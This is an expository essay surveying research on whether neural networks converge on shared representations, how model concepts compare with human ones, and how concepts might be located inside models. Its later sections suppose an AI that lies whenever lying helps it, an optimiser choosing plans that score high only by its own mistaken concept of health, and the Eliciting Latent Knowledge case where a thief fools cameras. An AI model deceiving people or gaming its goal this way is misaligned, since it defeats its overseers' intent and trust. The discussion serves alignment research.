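*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", regardless of their training objectives or the kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of one world, and networks trained on either are recovering that world.

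Huh and his co-authors first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more visual tasks encoded images more like one another. In their best-known experiment, they took pictures and captions from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to models trained only on images and the captions to models trained only on text, and measured how much a picture's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with its caption's. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of pictures.

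The resemblance was modest but above chance. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) re-measured one pair of models on the same 1,024 pictures and found an overlap of 0.135, meaning that a picture and its caption shared, on average, between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of convergence. Each task a network has to do rules out some encodings, so a network that does many tasks has fewer to choose from. A larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best encoding, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways to differ. These causes resemble Wentworth's argument that general competence and limited computing power push minds towards the same abstractions. Huh and colleagues also noted an important limit to convergence, since different senses may capture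 different information. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

### Scores that rise with size

The experiment compared small models with large ones, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can raise the scores.

One cause of inflated CKA scores is width, the number of values in each encoding. Suppose two networks encode the same n items with d random values per item. Each column of values in one network will correlate slightly with each column in the other by chance, and CKA adds up all d × d of these chance correlations. The expected score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.16 if each used 192 values per item, and about 0.89 if each used 8,192. The values in real encodings are not independent of one another, so the inflation is smaller, but greater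 width still raises the score.

Depth also inflates scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs, so the best score that arises by chance tends to be higher.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and her or his co-authors' method shuffles the items.

In the toy example, shuffling compares A's dog with B's bus, A's wolf with B's cat, and so on, which destroys any real correspondence but leaves width and depth unchanged. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times shows what scores arise by chance, and only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of these shuffled scores counts. When a study reports the best match over all layers, the correction also uses the best match over all layers in each shuffle.

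Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original experiment. The CKA score between a language model and the vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, which fell to 0.45 after correction. Correlations for other measures of overall pattern fell similarly, but the one for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that capable networks converge on which items are near each other, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

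### Links and distances

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap compares only small neighbourhoods and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by scoring models on small-scale and large-scale structure, each with and without distances.

To compare large-scale structure without comparing distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins every item into one network with the least total length. In the toy example, A's tree runs dog–wolf–cat–car–bus, and C's runs cat–wolf–dog–car–bus. The two trees share three of their four links, although the cat's position differs greatly.

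After the shuffling correction, tree overlap was above chance for all of the same 204 model pairs and, like neighbour overlap, generally rose with model size. The two scores were closely correlated (rank correlation 0.968). Convergence therefore extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

To bring distances in, the researchers gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as its lengths in the two models diverge:

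weight = exp(−|log(length in X) − log(length in Y)| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table gives the share of each score that remained and the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other.

| τ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one model | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
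| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The drop in scores means little by itself, because any mismatch lowers the score more under a stricter test. More importantly, larger models' tendency to score higher faded at both scales as the test became stricter. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models. Networks seem to be converging on which things to group together, and much less on how far apart to place them.

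### Agreement about categories

Both corrections used the original 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, so two models can pick the same neighbours because there are few alternatives. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million. Overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and overlap for the single nearest neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the measure does not simply fail in large collections.

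The researchers illustrate the problem with a photograph of a car. Given millions of alternatives, the vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable. When the researchers always compared the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Image and text models share broad categories but order the members of each category differently.

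Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this. When the researchers used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labelled photographs, agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a score based on ranking all the distances between items, an image model and a text model agreed only 51–58% as much as two good vision models did.

The upward trend has also weakened. In tests of 55 language models, newer ones did better on reasoning and knowledge but did not get correspondingly closer to the vision model. The trend partly continued for tests closer to plain text prediction, and the researchers did not scale up the vision side, which may have limited how close the models could get.

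This result supports the natural abstraction hypothesis more than it first appears to. The hypothesis is a claim about summaries, so it predicts agreement on "car" but not on which two cars are most alike. The result is still a problem for someone who needs a fine distinction. A thriving town and a town that merely reports thriving would probably be close neighbours in any encoding, and the models disagree about close neighbours.

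### Features that recur

Similarity scores compare whole encodings, but designers want to find a particular concept. One popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each encoding as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a dictionary of thousands. A feature might correspond to an attribute such as "furry" or "has wheels".

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained a sparse dictionary on each of 30 sets of encodings from 24 text, image and mixed models. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, with 32 to 128 active for any item. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the sparse features than between the original encodings, especially when one model worked on images and the other on text. The researchers also looked for the best one-to-one matching between two models' features. This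 matching scored thousands of standard deviations above a shuffled baseline, so chance can't explain it, but the score doesn't measure how many individual features have a good counterpart.

The proposed explanation is that each object has a small set of attributes that is the same for every model. Models differ in the direction they assign to each attribute, how much weight they give it, and random error. Two objects with many attributes in common will be close together in any good model, though their exact distance depends on the weights. This would account for models agreeing on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

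It competes with Huh and colleagues' suggestion that networks converge on a table of how much more often things occur together than chance would predict. Bangachev and colleagues object that this table may differ between datasets and between images and text. The table would also have billions of rows, and nobody has shown that encodings of a few thousand numbers can approximate it.

If random error comes from too little data, models should agree less about rare things. Across common English words, agreement between language models and text encoders did fall steadily as words became rarer, roughly in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency. The trend also held for nouns, verbs and adjectives separately. Concepts that rarely appear in training data are therefore the least likely to be shared. The largest models tested had about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models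 have.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a more direct test that uses one dictionary for several language models. An adapter fitted to each model first converts its encodings into a common format. When two models processed the same text, their 32 most active features overlapped with a score of about 0.6, meaning that about 24 of the 32 were shared. A model not used to train the dictionary scored in the same range. One feature responded to numbers and another to nationalities, whichever model processed the text. The adapters may account for some of this overlap, so the result shows that the models' encodings can share a dictionary, but not that each model would have arrived at it alone.

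*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that autoencoders with the same functional behaviour need not have reproducible features. A feature that fails to recur may therefore reflect the autoencoder rather than the model being studied.

### Translating without a dictionary

A stricter test of shared structure is to translate one model's encodings into another's without using any text that both models have encoded. This is like matching two unlabeled maps of a country by the arrangement of their towns. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called vec2vec.

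A translator network learned to convert between two text models' encodings from a million examples of each, made from different passages. Training rewarded translations that a second network could not tell from genuine encodings, that returned to their starting point when translated back, and that kept the relations between passages intact. In tests on new passages in batches of 8,192, the translated encoding was closest to the correct one between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models.

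Some of these pairs were easy because three of the models had encodings so similar that the right passage could be found without translation. For most pairs, matching without translation almost never worked. The translator was less reliable on unfamiliar material. Between the text models GTR and E5, its success rate was 84% on passages like those it trained on, 53% on tweets and 1% on hospital records.

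Blind matching can work between images and words too. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched categories in a vision model to names in a language model by finding the pairing that best lined up the two models' tables of similarities. With ten categories, the best result was a perfect match. A classifier built this way, with no labelled pictures, got 51.1% of images right, compared with 10% for guessing.

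Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. They found that success at translating whole encodings between models does not reliably mean success at matching individual concepts one to one, or vice versa. A translator might convert every encoding correctly even though one model's "dog" feature is spread over several features in the other. They also found that methods that use only the overall distribution of each model's encodings, with no matched examples, failed to pair individual items in real models. Matching 1% of the data was enough to fix this.

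The two findings are compatible, because the successful translator worked between text models with similar training objectives, under more constraints, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts. The 1% figure is encouraging for attaching a goal to a concept, because people can supply a few matched examples and the models' shared structure determines the rest of the translation.

### Why the encodings resemble one another

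Trained models may appear to converge because they learn about the same world, learn from the same human-made data, or have similar designs, or because the measures exaggerate their similarity. The shuffling correction shows that the measures account for much of the apparent convergence in overall pattern, but not for the shared neighbours, which remain after the correction.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image and language models and varied the fraction of training examples each pair shared. Models that shared more data generally had more similar encodings. The researchers then trained models on the same 800,000 images of coloured shapes and digits but varied the task. One model might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name shape, digit and colour. Models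 with more similar tasks had more similar encodings, and sharing both data and task had the strongest effect.

So shared data does cause similarity, and large language models share a lot of data because many train on the same crawls of the web. The task result supports one of the causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. It also supports the critics who say that concepts depend on goals, as in the pixel game, because the models encoded identical images differently. But these models were small and narrow, and Wentworth's claim is about general ones.

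To tell whether models converge because of the world or because of shared human data, we need models trained on something other than human writing and photographs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of symbols, and others take the positions of its atoms in space, often with training data from physical simulations. The representations of these two types were more alike than those of the best-matched vision and language models. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately also had representations closer to those of the best model.

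This is the best available evidence that convergence doesn't require human descriptions of the world. But shared data could explain part of the trend, because the best model and many of the other strong ones had trained on the dataset that supplied the test materials. Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data mattered more than design on familiar materials, where two models with different designs and the same dataset were more alike than two with the same design and different datasets.

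The order reversed when models trained on materials processed large molecules unlike anything in their training. Their encodings grouped by model design, and nearly all the models performed badly while closely resembling one another, because they all lost the same information. Models can therefore agree because they miss the same information, so a high similarity score on unusual cases is not in itself a good sign.

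In astronomy, models' encodings can be checked against the physical properties of galaxies. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) gave galaxy images from different telescopes to eleven families of models, most of them trained on everyday pictures. It tested how well a linear formula could predict each galaxy's mass, distance (through redshift) and star formation rate from the encodings. Larger models did better, and models that did well on images from one telescope also did well on images from another that records different wavelengths. Neighbour overlap also rose with accuracy on the physical properties, while CKA did not. This held even between images and spectra, which record how a galaxy's light divides by wavelength.

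These experiments suggest that a shared world produces some of the convergence, but they don't show how much. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the methods for producing encodings may impose some structure of their own, and that all the data comes from conditions on Earth. A clean test would require training highly capable general models with different designs on entirely separate data, which no experiment has done yet.

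### What a similar encoding refers to

Even a perfect similarity score would not show what two models' concepts refer to. Suppose the five items are towns. One network encodes the actual wellbeing of each town's residents, and another encodes their average answers to a wellbeing survey. If the towns are spaced the same way on both, the two networks get a perfect score on every measure above. Only towns where the survey answers don't match actual wellbeing can reveal that one network tracks the referent and the other a signal of it.

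*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) connects similarity scores to a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and occasionally when a horse passes in bad light. That state correlates with dogs, but it correlates even better with "dog, or horse in bad light", and also with a certain pattern of light on the retina. Correlation alone cannot determine which of these the state represents. Similarity scores are built from correlations of this kind, so they have the same limitation, and two models with the same encoding could share an error as easily as a concept.

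One influential answer in philosophy is that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, which depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Earlier versions tied function to biological evolution, which would exclude AI. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well, provided the state helps the system succeed at something. On this account, researchers have to study how later parts of a model use an encoding to learn what it refers to. Landau and Keren recommend such studies over further comparisons of encodings.

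The galaxy experiment avoids some of this difficulty because astronomers can check what an encoding tracks by using estimates of a galaxy's mass based on far more data than either image contains. Nobody has a comparable measurement of wellbeing for checking whether an encoding tracks it.

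## Measuring whether a model's concepts match human ones

Different models could share a concept that still differs from the human one. Designers who want to use a model's concept of injury, for example, need to know that it matches what people mean by injury. Researchers can't observe human concepts directly, so they infer them from how people learn words, how their brains respond to pictures, which things they find alike, and where they draw the edges of a category.

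### Learning a word from a few examples

The earlier calculation about pictures showed that a child who learns "apple" from one or two examples can't be considering every possible meaning. If each example rules out half of the meanings a learner is still considering, three examples can narrow at most eight possible meanings to one.

Adults can learn new categories from a few examples. In an experiment from *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), 150 people saw three examples of each of 18 invented classes, with names such as "gix" and "gip", and then sorted new items into the classes. The most common answer was right 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The mistakes also followed a pattern, with people often confusing gix and gip because they found it hard to see whether an edge was clean or fuzzy.

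Young children also make systematic mistakes, such as using one word for several related animals. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) turns this into a test for artificial word learners. Some of the words cover a single visual category, some cover two similar categories, and some join two unrelated ones. A learner whose candidate meanings resemble a child's should do well on the similar pairs and badly on the unrelated ones. If it learned a word for "dog or teapot" as easily as a word for "dog or wolf", its candidate meanings would differ from a child's.

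Fast learning alone wouldn't show that a machine shares human concepts. If a machine learned words as quickly as a child does, it would also be choosing from a short list of possible meanings, but its list could differ from ours.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a school exam can test a person's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake. The paper uses "keystone" to mean a smallest set of questions that only a person with the right concept would answer correctly. A machine might pass the same questions with a concept no person would have, such as a haiku rule that doesn't apply to poems about trains.

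### Brain recordings

Researchers can avoid choosing questions by comparing a model's internal activity with brain activity. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for 594 vision models and 36 language models in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They used fMRI recordings of activity across the brains of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. The vision models processed the same photographs, and the language models processed a caption for each one.

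For each of 180 brain regions, the researchers worked out how similarly the region responded to the two photographs in every possible pair. They did the same with each model's encodings and compared the two tables of similarities using CKA, the measure of overall pattern described earlier. A model's final score was its average match with the 5% of regions it matched best.

Better models matched the brain more closely. For language models, brain match had a correlation of 0.89 with performance on standard tests. For vision models, it had a correlation of 0.53 with accuracy at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Among models with copies saved during training, brain match rose before test scores did. In one family of language models, it levelled off after about 10% of training, when scores were only about half their maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like encodings may be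 a step toward ability.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, computed the match differently. They reduced each vision model's encoding of a photograph to 300 numbers and fitted a formula that uses those numbers to predict the activity of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. They then tested the formula on photographs they had not used to fit it.

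No model could predict a voxel perfectly, because the brain's response to the same photograph varies from one showing to the next. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that a perfect model could get:

ceiling = signal variance / (signal variance + remaining noise variance)

Suppose the variance of the signal in a voxel is half the variance of the noise in a single showing, and each person sees every photograph three times. Averaging the three responses cuts the noise variance to a third, so the ceiling is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33), or 60% of the variation. A model that predicts 36% of the variation has reached 60% of the ceiling. In Yu's study, large models typically reached about the same share of the ceiling in brain areas that respond to bodies.

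Yu and colleagues also found that models that match the brain better tend to resemble the best-performing model more closely and handle new photographs better. All three measures were higher in models whose encodings vary in fewer directions around any given photograph. These results fit the idea that good models and brains are approaching the same encoding. But models of the same design resembled each other much more than they resembled models of other designs, so the builders' choices still clearly affect the encoding.

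A correlation across models can't establish that any of them shares a concept with people. It measures whether more capable models tend to match the brain better, not how well any of them matches it. If five models had brain scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 and exam scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the correlation would be 1, even though all five matched the brain poorly. Yu's 60% is more informative here because it is a level rather than a ranking.

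Model size could also produce the correlation without any shared concept. Larger models tend to do better on tests, and their wider encodings can raise a CKA score by themselves. Shen and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that measures based on nearest neighbours ranked the models in much the same order.

A match over photographs could come from coarse groupings such as animals, food and street scenes, as it did for networks A and B in the earlier toy example. The language models were given only one-sentence captions, not the photographs, so their match can reflect only what the captions preserve. A formula that predicts a voxel's response from 300 numbers may also rely on information that the model hardly uses.

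The choice of measure matters too, because "brain-like" can mean several things. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, compared how information flows inside 151 models with how regions connect in a resting brain, rather than comparing responses to pictures. Among 30 vision models, this match did not correlate significantly with accuracy (r = 0.266, p = 0.156). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.57, a range that includes Shen's figure for vision models, so the result is only weak evidence against a link.

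### Judging which things are alike

Psychologists often study concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. The largest collection of these answers, from the THINGS project, has 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. Researchers can ask a language model the same question in words. For a vision model, they can compare its encodings of the three objects, find the two that are closest, and count the third object as the model's answer.

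Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgements of this kind from models, including ChatGPT-3.5. They found that 66 numbers per object were enough to summarise the answers, and many had an obvious meaning, such as how closely the object is related to animals. The objects clustered much as they do for people, though they note that the models' concepts are not identical to human ones.

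In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested which of 77 open models come closest to people. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as "lion", "banjo" and "car", and used its answers to build a map on which similar objects lie close together. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each map to fit one built from human judgements. A model's score was the share of the variation in the human map that its map reproduced.

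Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of a good score. Larger models also did better, but size had no separate effect once the researchers controlled for other design features. Training on images as well as text didn't help, although the sample included few such models.

Ability at other tasks did not reliably predict how well a model's concepts matched people's. GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9 on a hard reasoning test, matched people less well than open models with much lower scores. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, matched people notably well, so patterns in human writing seem to be enough to produce much of the match.

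This weakens the match as evidence for natural abstractions. If capable minds arrived at human concepts because of how the world is structured, the most capable models should match people best, and training on human requests shouldn't matter so much. Furniture and containers also matched better than animals and food, which weakens the evidence further, because animals fall into kinds regardless of people and furniture doesn't. A model trained on human text may learn about an object mainly from what people do with it.

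How well a vision model's concepts match human ones also depends heavily on what people chose to teach it. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares models trained on the usual 1,000 categories with models trained on far fewer, broader ones. The models trained on broader categories matched human judgements better for over 80% of the 1,854 objects. Google DeepMind (2025) published a map of one vision model's encodings in which pictures of a buffalo, a spider and grass lie close together. After researchers adjusted the model using human judgements, animals, food and furniture formed separate clusters.

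This is fairly good news for a designer, because a model that doesn't group things as people do can learn to. The news is less good if the plan relies on the AI having the concept before anyone teaches it.

Some features of human concepts may be harder to learn from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models came close to people on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, but not on those that do. This could matter for a goal about pain or comfort. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) reports an Italian study that compared the examples people and models gave for everyday categories. Fewer than a quarter of the models' examples matched those people gave. This is weaker evidence of a different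 concept than a wrong judgement about membership would be, because people can name different examples of a category and still agree on what belongs in it.

### Is an olive a vehicle?

Asking a model whether a car is a vehicle reveals little, because the answer appears many times in its training text. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) asked questions that hardly anyone writes down, such as whether an olive is a vehicle. They took objects from a classic psychological study by Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, and asked models and people about each object's own category and categories it plainly didn't belong to.

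Models' categories differed from people's in surprising ways. Some models put "words" among vehicles and clothing, several counted vegetables as fruit, and some classed objects from other categories as weapons. Rane and colleagues also showed that such errors lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks.

A model that calls certain vegetables fruit may be using another human rule, since botanists classify cucumbers as fruit. But classifying words as a type of clothing follows no human rule, and that kind of error is more worrying because a designer wouldn't think to look for it.

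Mancoridis and colleagues found a different kind of error, in which models misapplied concepts they had just explained correctly. They tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to judge whether an example fit the concept, write their own example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

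"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" found that models that had correctly defined a concept still got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They also got about 27% of the judging tasks wrong, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. It calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that were only façades. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

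A model with a consistent but unusual concept would still accept its own examples of that concept. To test for this consistency, the researchers had models produce examples of a concept and then asked them, in a fresh conversation, whether the examples were valid. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, with rates of about 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

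Mancoridis and colleagues argued from examples that people who can define a concept wouldn't make these mistakes, but they did not measure how often people do. The models they tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are far more capable. Still, *PotARCin* (2026) finds a similar problem in five models on visual puzzles, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few demonstrations. The models wrote their rule as a program, which researchers ran to compare its results with the models' other answers. When the program was right but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time on one set of puzzles and 17.1% on another, so in these cases the models were mostly not applying their own rule.

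Definitions may also be a poor test because models can accept false ones. In the software engineering study *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers gave models falsified definitions without disclosing the changes, and every model accepted 69 of them. One false definition omitted the words "in a primary element", so that a standby part would take over after any failure, not just a failure of the part it backs up. Some models noticed an error like this while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. The models seem to have relied more on their familiarity with the correct wording than on the text they were given.

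### Why typical cases agree and edges differ

People also have trouble at the edges of categories. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they are slower and less accurate when classifying unusual members, such as penguins among birds. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares language models with classic data in which people rated a robin as a typical bird and a bat as an untypical one. The models largely reproduced the broad human categories but were much worse at telling which members are typical. Studdiford and colleagues also found that models match people best on objects that people consider typical.

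A category is useful because many features go together, and it becomes unclear where they come apart. Suppose one learner has come to recognise birds by their feathers and another by their flight:

| Animal | Feathers | Flies | Is it a bird, going by feathers? | Is it a bird, going by flight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sparrow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dog | No | No | No | No |
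| Penguin | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bat | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If 99% of the animals the learners meet are like the first three, they will agree 99% of the time. Neither has much reason to change its rule, because it rarely meets an animal that would correct it. Their concepts can therefore get a high similarity score even if their boundaries differ.

A 1% disagreement may be tolerable in a system that only describes the world, but it is much more serious in one that searches for the best way to achieve a goal. Suppose an AI compares 10,000 plans for making a town's residents healthy, and its concept of "healthy" differs from the human one in 100 of them. A random plan would be one of those 100 only 1% of the time. But making people healthy is hard, and some of the 100 may score highest by producing something that only the AI counts as health. If so, an AI that picks the highest-scoring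 plan will pick one of them every time.

### Testing one concept

These studies suggest how researchers might test a single concept, such as "dishonest" in the earlier puzzles about ant traps and ambushes, before relying on it.

1. **Choose the cases before testing the model.** Include typical ones (lying about a debt), edge cases (an ambush, a false white flag) and implausible ones (a thunderstorm). Add cases in which a signal of honesty and the real thing come apart, such as a true statement that someone makes in order to mislead.
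2. **Ask people, and measure how far they agree.** *Concept Alignment* (2024) notes that agreement is hard to reach even between humans, and suggests a practical aim: that talking with an AI should work as well as talking with a person. One person's agreement with the majority therefore plays the same role as the noise ceiling in a brain study.
3. **Have the model use the concept in several ways.** It should define "dishonest", judge the cases, write new examples and change honest examples into dishonest ones, each in a separate conversation. Then ask it to judge its own examples. A model that contradicts itself has no single concept to compare with the human one.
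4. **Score each kind of case separately.** Typical cases can easily hide the rest.
5. **Look for a matching encoding.** If researchers can find an internal encoding that predicts the model's answers on typical cases, they should check whether it also predicts them on edge cases. An encoding that fails there would be a poor place to attach a goal.
6. **Search for disagreement.** Ask testers, or another AI, to find cases that the model is sure about and people reject. Include new cases in every round, because a model could otherwise learn the answers.

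Invented figures show why the fourth step matters:

| Cases | Number | One person agrees with the majority | The model agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90 | 98% | 97% |
| Edge | 10 | 80% | 60% |
| All | 100 | 96.2% | 93.3% |

The overall scores are less than three points apart. But guessing would get 50% on yes-or-no questions, so on the edge cases the model's score is only a third of the way from chance to a typical person's score.

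If a model and the majority agree on all 300 cases in a random sample, researchers can be 95% confident only that the two disagree on less than about 1% of cases like these. An AI choosing among a million such cases could still have up to about 10,000 disagreements to find, so the search in the last step is more useful than a larger sample.

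## Attaching a goal to a concept inside a model

A model could pass every test of its concept "dishonest", including the edge cases, and still lie whenever lying helped it, as a skilled fraudster does. To turn the concept into a goal, designers have to find it inside the model, make sure it represents dishonesty rather than what people would call dishonest, and make the model's choices depend on it.

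### Finding the concept

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal activity. To look for "dishonest", they take a few thousand statements that people have labelled, run the model on each one, and record the list of numbers h that one of its layers produces. They then search for weights w and a constant b that make the score

w · h + b

positive for the dishonest statements and negative for the others. The weights pick out a direction in the space of encodings, and the score measures how far a statement lies along it.

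A probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples. If most of the dishonest statements are about money, it may have found a "money" direction. It can also find information that the model never uses. Researchers check whether the model uses a direction by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activity while it runs and watching what changes. If the model lies more when they add the direction and less when they subtract it, later parts of the network must be using it. This is a practical version of Shea's idea that what a state represents depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

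Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but someone still has to pick the right feature from a dictionary of thousands. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder features recognised harmful requests less reliably than ordinary probes, especially when the requests were of an unfamiliar kind.

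Researchers can also look at single neurons. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of them. A neuron activates to some degree for each word the model reads, then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by that degree, to the model's running state. For years most researchers thought single neurons were a poor place to look for concepts, partly because one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

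Several groups challenged this view in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These estimates come from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, and Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds. Many odd-looking combinations turn out to be offshoots of one original job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

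Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model pushes the output towards the word "John" whether the text is about who wrote the fourth Gospel or about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires did not mention John, so a designer who relied on it would have misjudged what the neuron does.

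A neuron's meaning is also clearest when it fires strongly. Cammarata's "Titanic" neuron fires weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. In the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge using only the description could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and the descriptions are least precise on near misses, which are the cases that matter for a goal.

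The same agents wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word-pieces. This is good evidence that the agents understood the neurons. It also shows how easily a search can push an internal reading beyond anything that ordinary experience produces, which would be a problem if an AI's goal were defined by that reading.

The claim that neurons are clean has critics. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one needed per word to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, and the result is compatible with it, since a model can use many neurons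 that each have one clear job. But a designer who finds a clean "dishonest" neuron may have found only a small part of what the model uses to recognise dishonesty. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers compared neurons with other tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Labels therefore still help with detection, which matters because the people who provide them make mistakes.

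### What is true and what a person would say

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked how to get an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and hold a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent both the picture and the empty stand behind it, but a person watching the footage would see nothing wrong.

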